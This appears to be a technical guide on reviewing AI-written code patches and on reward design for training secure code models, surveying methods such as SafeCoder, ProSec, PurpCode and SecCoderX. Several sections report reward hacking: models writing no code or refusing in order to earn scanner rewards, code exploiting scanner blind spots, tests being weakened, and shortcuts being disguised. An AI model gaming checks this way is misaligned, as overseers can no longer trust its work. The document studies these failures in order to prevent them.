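| Check | Result | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the changed files | Only the redirect code has changed | Continue |
| Run the functional tests | Ordinary redirects work | Continue |
| Compare scans from before and after | No new warnings | Continue, without treating this as proof of safety |
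| Ask a second model for a specific attack | It suggests putting a line break in the address | Test it |
| Send that request to a running test server | The response sets an extra cookie | Revise the patch |

The attack has to go through the running server because some web libraries remove line breaks themselves, which would make the reviewer's concern a false alarm. Here the attack works, so the patch needs a repair before it can be merged. There's no need to reject it, because the cause is clear and the repair is small.

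The programmer should send the agent the successful request and the rule that an address must never add another header. The test server must then pass both the attack test and the original functional tests.

The repair removes line breaks but doesn't restrict where a redirect leads, so an attacker might still use a link to buildbot to send visitors to a fake login page. Banning all outside addresses could break logins that use another company's service, so the site's owner has to decide which destinations to allow.

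After the revision, the decision could follow these rules:

| Decision | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Merge | The functional tests pass, the attack that worked before now fails, the owner has settled the policy, and no serious review finding remains open |
| Revise | An attack succeeds or a required rule is missing, but the cause is clear and the agent can repair it without changing the design |
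| Reject | The patch rewrites unrelated login code, weakens existing tests, or still fails after repeated repairs |

If two reviewers disagree about a serious problem and no test can settle it, a person with security experience should decide. Luo and colleagues did this whenever a model's two ratings of a repair differed by more than 20 points out of 100. The model had access to a known correct repair, which a programmer usually doesn't have, so disagreements may be more common in practice.

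This procedure combines results from separate experiments, none of which tested it as a whole. It also takes too long for many small changes. Changing the colour of a button may need only the functional tests and a quick look at the files, whereas code that handles logins, outside input or private data justifies every step.

The programmer should merge the attack test along with the redirect patch. If a later edit removes the protection, the test will fail, even if nobody remembers why the protection was there.

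## Training models to write code that works and is secure

Programmers have to repeat a security reminder or review for every edit. Training could instead change what a model writes by default, but only if it rewards code for being secure as well as for working.

### Why functional tests are not enough

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and for programming tasks it often comes from functional tests.

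A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task:

```
advantage  =  (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes Wagtail's link function four times and only functional tests set the reward:

| Patch | Functional tests | Reward | Advantage |
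|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every outside address into the page | pass | 1 | +1 |
| Accepts only safe types of address | pass | 1 | +1 |
| Produces broken links | fail | 0 | −1 |
| Crashes | fail | 0 | −1 |

The first patch lets an attacker run a program in an administrator's browser and the second prevents this, but both receive the same reward, so training does not favor the safe one. If the model starts out writing the vulnerable version four times as often as the safe one, it also earns rewards for it four times as often.

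*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a patch from real training data that passed its tests although it stopped a service that issues access tokens from requiring an encrypted connection and checking the signature method. In 55 of 60 cases, the audit's tool could write a missing test that the reference patch passes and the training patch fails.

### Early methods: pairs of programs

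Before researchers used reinforcement learning for security, they fine-tuned models, which means they continued training them on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) presented SafeCoder, which fine-tunes models on pairs of secure and vulnerable programs. They searched 145 million commits for likely security fixes and used CodeQL to confirm that each fix removed a warning. Only 465 examples remained after cleaning, so they added pairs from the older SVEN project to reach 1,268.

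In one pair, two functions create an encryption key and differ only in its length, which is 2,048 bits in the secure version and 1,024 in the other. SafeCoder trains only on the tokens (words or parts of words) that differ:

```
secure program:      loss = − Σ m × log P(token)
vulnerable program:  loss = − Σ m × log(1 − P(token))
```

Training lowers a loss in which m is 1 where the programs differ and 0 elsewhere, so the model learns to write "2048" and avoid "1024" without relearning the rest of the code. The researchers also added ordinary instructions to the training data so that the model would stay useful.

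Across six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, 89% to 93% of the programs were secure, compared with 59% to 70% after the same training without the pairs. Scores on HumanEval fell by 1 to 3 points. But He and colleagues measured security with CodeQL, which they had also used to select much of the training data. They checked only that the programs in the security test parsed or compiled, not that they worked.

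To get more data, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, had a language model invent tasks that tempt a programmer into a particular weakness. The model in training attempted each task. When a scanner found a flaw, the same model fixed its own code, which gave a pair for training:

```
loss = − log σ( β × (average log P of preferred code − average log P of rejected code) − γ )
```

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly differences count, and γ is the margin by which the preferred code's score should exceed the other's. The researchers preferred the fixed program for risky tasks. For ordinary tasks, they preferred normal code to the fixed program, because otherwise the model might add the same protection everywhere.

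ProSec cut the share of vulnerable programs from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama-7B. Both models also did slightly better on separate functional tests. The ordinary pairs were essential for keeping the code functional. When Xu and colleagues kept only 10% of them, the vulnerable share fell to 6%, but the functional score fell to 15%, compared with 45% when they kept 70%.

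### PurpCode: a scanner sets the reward

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model answers requests with the relevant security rules in front of it, such as loading YAML files with Python's safe loader (the Python counterpart of the mistake in Kimi-K3's import feature). The researchers keep answers that pass their checks and fine-tune the model to produce them without those specific rules.
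2. The model then practises on about 143,000 tasks with reinforcement learning. Of these, 78,000 are coding requests likely to produce a vulnerability and 46,000 are ordinary programming problems with tests. The rest concern attacks and general security questions.

For the risky requests, the reward was based on warnings from Amazon's code scanner, CodeGuru. At first, any answer without a warning received a reward of 1, so models learned to get the reward by writing no code. Liu and colleagues then changed the reward to 1 only for answers containing secure code, 0.8 for refusals and 0 for vulnerable code.

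Refusing can still earn a higher reward than trying. A model that writes secure code 65% of the time would average 0.65 for trying and 0.8 for refusing. In practice, refusal did not become the usual response. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 97% of a set of harmless coding requests with secure code, up from 84%, perhaps because other training tasks penalised needless refusals.

The rewards for risky requests also did not depend on whether the code worked. The results for the 14-billion model show why that matters:

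| Benchmark | What counts as success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec | No CodeQL warning | 39.6% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval | No CodeGuru warning | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Works and is secure | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+ | Works | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+ | Works | 68.5% | 66.4% |

The model nearly eliminated scanner warnings on one benchmark but hardly improved on CWEval, the only one that tests function and security together. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, so the benchmark probably has 25 tasks and the gain is probably a single task.

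### SecCoderX: a trained model sets the reward

Scanners are slow and often need code that compiles. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, a method that replaces them with a trained judge. A language model was given known vulnerable code, listed projects it might belong to, and wrote coding requests likely to produce the same flaw. The resulting 24,000 requests cover 24 kinds of weakness in five languages.

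The judge is a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on vulnerability datasets and GPT-4.1's explanations, and it receives the name of the weakness to look for. On four test sets it found 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable.

The requests came without functional tests, so the reward compares each program with the model's answer before training:

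```
reward = format + V + L + V × L × (1 + similarity)
```

The format term is 1 for correctly marked code. V is 2 if the judge classifies the program as secure and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the earlier answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. Similarity measures how alike the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

| Program | Judged secure | Judged vulnerable |
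|---|---|---|
| Same length, similarity 0.8 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Empty | −3 | not applicable |
| 60% longer, similarity 0.8 | −6.2 | −1 |

The formula punishes empty code, but because it multiplies a bonus by a penalty, a program that is too long earns less when it is secure than when it is vulnerable, as the last row shows. Adding six lines of checks to a ten-line function is enough to cause this. Wu and colleagues chose the limits to allow moderate additions, so the problem mostly affects short functions that need a lot of protection.

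They trained three models and averaged the results over CyberSecEval and CWEval:

| Model | Secure | Function score | Security weighted by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0% → 49.0% | 39.4% → 41.8% | 20.0% → 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6% → 55.4% | 52.4% → 51.0% | 28.4% → 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6% → 54.0% | 57.3% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 35.8% |

The scores in the last column include partial credit for secure programs that pass only some functional tests, so they are a more lenient measure than a joint pass rate. Even so, the gains are only 2 to 3.5 points. The gain of about 10% reported in the paper is relative to the starting scores.

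Older methods did worse in this comparison. On CWEval, the weighted score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 32.9% to 16.0% with SafeCoder and to 25.0% with ProSec, mainly because less of the code worked. The test is a little unfair to SafeCoder because He and colleagues did not design it for models already trained to follow instructions.

### Sum, product or gate

When a task has tests for both function and security, there are several ways to combine them. Let F be the share of functional tests that a patch passes, and let S be 1 if it resists the attacks and 0 if not. Three simple rewards are:

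```
sum      =  0.5 × F + 0.5 × S
product  =  F × S
gate     =  0 unless all functional tests pass; then 0.5, plus 0.5 if S = 1
```

Suppose an over-restrictive version of the Wagtail function removes every outside address. It stops the attack but fails three of ten functional tests:

| Patch | F | S | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works but is vulnerable | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
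| Over-restrictive | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Empty, if the security check passes it | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken and vulnerable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the functionality and security rewards gives an empty patch the same total as a working but vulnerable one. On a hard task where no attempt works, the empty patch has the highest reward in its group, so the model learns to submit empty patches. Multiplying the two rewards gives an empty patch zero, but it still gives the over-restrictive patch a high reward.

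Setting F to 0 unless every functional test passes fixes that, but then the product rewards only complete success. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, all eight attempts fail in about two-thirds of groups. Every attempt in those groups gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The gate gives the model an intermediate goal.

The size of the reward for code that works but is insecure affects how strongly training favors security. Suppose a patch gets a reward of 1 if it works and is secure, 0.5 if it works but is insecure, and 0 if it doesn't work. Suppose also that adding a protection lowers the chance that a patch works from 90% to 70%, but raises the secure share of working patches from 20% to 60%. The chance that a patch both works and is secure rises from 18% to 42%, but the average reward rises only from 0.54 to 0.56. If the reward for insecure working code were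 0.2 instead of 0.5, the average would rise from 0.32 to 0.48.

None of the three formulas penalises a restriction that the functional tests don't cover. For example, a link function that blocks email addresses gets a full score if no test includes an email address.

Published methods combine the rewards for function and security in different ways. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds them, with weights of 0.6 for function and 0.4 for a clean Bandit scan. In its pilot evaluation, every program passed the scan, so the security term added 0.4 to every score and did not distinguish between programs. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate for edits to whole projects. It gives −1 for no patch, −0.75 for a patch that can't be applied, −0.5 for one that fails both kinds of test, 0.5 for working code and 1 for code that is also secure.

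*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) guards against two other shortcuts. It scores each edit against the project's original state, so changing nothing earns zero, and it ignores changes to test files, so an agent can't raise its score by weakening the tests. These studies did not compare the sum, product and gate on the same model and tasks, so the case for a gate rests mostly on the arithmetic of combining the scores.

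### When training exploits the check

A good reward formula doesn't help if the security check is wrong. False alarms teach a model to avoid harmless code or add needless restrictions, while missed flaws let vulnerable code earn the full reward. Scanners miss the same patterns every time, so training can reinforce those patterns, whereas random errors would mostly slow training down. For example, if a scanner flags a dangerous command only when the program calls it directly, code that makes the call through a helper function scores higher, and the model learns to write such code more often.

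*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* shows how much the check matters. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with the same sum, half for function and half for security, and changed only the source of the security score. One source was REAL, a program analyser from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), whose detectors use approximations and don't cover every kind of weakness. Another was SecCodePRM, a model trained to score code security. The third was FALCON, which attacks the running program. These are the joint pass rates on hidden tests:

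| Source of the security score | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM, averaged | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON averaged with one of the others | 52% to 57% | 71% to 77% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily, but with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the smaller model's joint pass rate eventually fell. Adding FALCON to either of two weak checks helped, but averaging the two weak checks didn't.

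During training, FALCON uses only its fixed rules, and anything they don't flag counts as secure, including code that its attacks never reach. The researchers accept this because repeated false alarms would push the model towards over-defensive code. With this approach, an empty program could earn the security half of the reward, and a model might learn to resist only the saved attacks used in training.

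Researchers can also repair a test when a model starts exploiting it. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue against punishing suspicious attempts, since this may teach the model to disguise its shortcuts. Their system leaves the reward for such an attempt unchanged and fixes the faulty test while training continues, so that the shortcut later stops working.

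### Edits in real repositories

Most results so far are for short programs. There is little evidence about training agents to add features safely to existing projects, and the most direct comes from SecureVibe, which trained Qwen 3.5 35B on writing web applications from scratch and adding features to real repositories. It built the repository tasks with the SusVibes method.

They started from a difference in behaviour. On tasks where both models wrote working code, Qwen planned and tested for the relevant risk far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. They therefore fine-tuned it on 1,648 examples that included planning for risks and writing security tests, as well as ordinary and secure coding. From there they tried two continuations:

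- **Reinforcement learning** used the gated reward and kept only groups with different scores and at least one positive one.
- **Hint-guided training** ran the same model twice. One copy saw hints about the weakness and the other did not. Training moved the second copy's choice of each token towards the first copy's.

On tasks kept out of training, the two kinds of work gave very different results. Each cell shows the functional pass rate, then the joint pass rate:

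| Model | 420 web application tasks | 100 repository tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.7% / 18.5% | 58.3% / 13.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 47.7% / 32.2% | 62.0% / 12.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 51.0% / 33.9% | 60.7% / 14.0% |
| Then hint-guided training | 46.8% / 32.9% | 60.0% / 15.3% |

The paper reports that hint-guided training improved security by an average of 8.2 points, with gains of 14.5 points on new applications and 2.0 on repository edits. With 100 tasks, a 2-point gain could easily be due to chance. One likely reason for the smaller gain on repository edits is that the model had few successes to learn from. During reinforcement learning, about 30% of attempts at web applications earned the full reward, compared with 15% for repository tasks.

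Fine-tuning only on successful secure solutions lowered the joint pass rate on repository tasks to 9.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model copied how those solutions worked without learning to look for risks.

### Weaknesses absent from training

A model that learns to avoid only the flaws in its training data will still make others. On kinds of weakness that SafeCoder's training data did not cover, security hardly changed or fell slightly for three models and rose by 10 points for another.

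SecureVibe did better. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving kinds of weakness missing from its training data, hint-guided training raised the joint pass rate from 7.7% (6 tasks) to 19.2% (15 tasks), which is unlikely to be chance. Much of the gain may come from completing more features, since the number of working features rose from 16 to 30. The conditional security rate, which is the share of working features that were also secure, rose from 38% to 50%, but with so few tasks that change could be luck. The agents had often searched online for the original patches, so the researchers forbade this during the evaluation.

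Training may also carry over to other programming languages. *CyberForge* (2026) put 1,034 vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects and used them to fine-tune three Gemma 4 models. The models became better at repairing vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, although none of those languages were in the training data. These gains are in repair rather than in writing new features.
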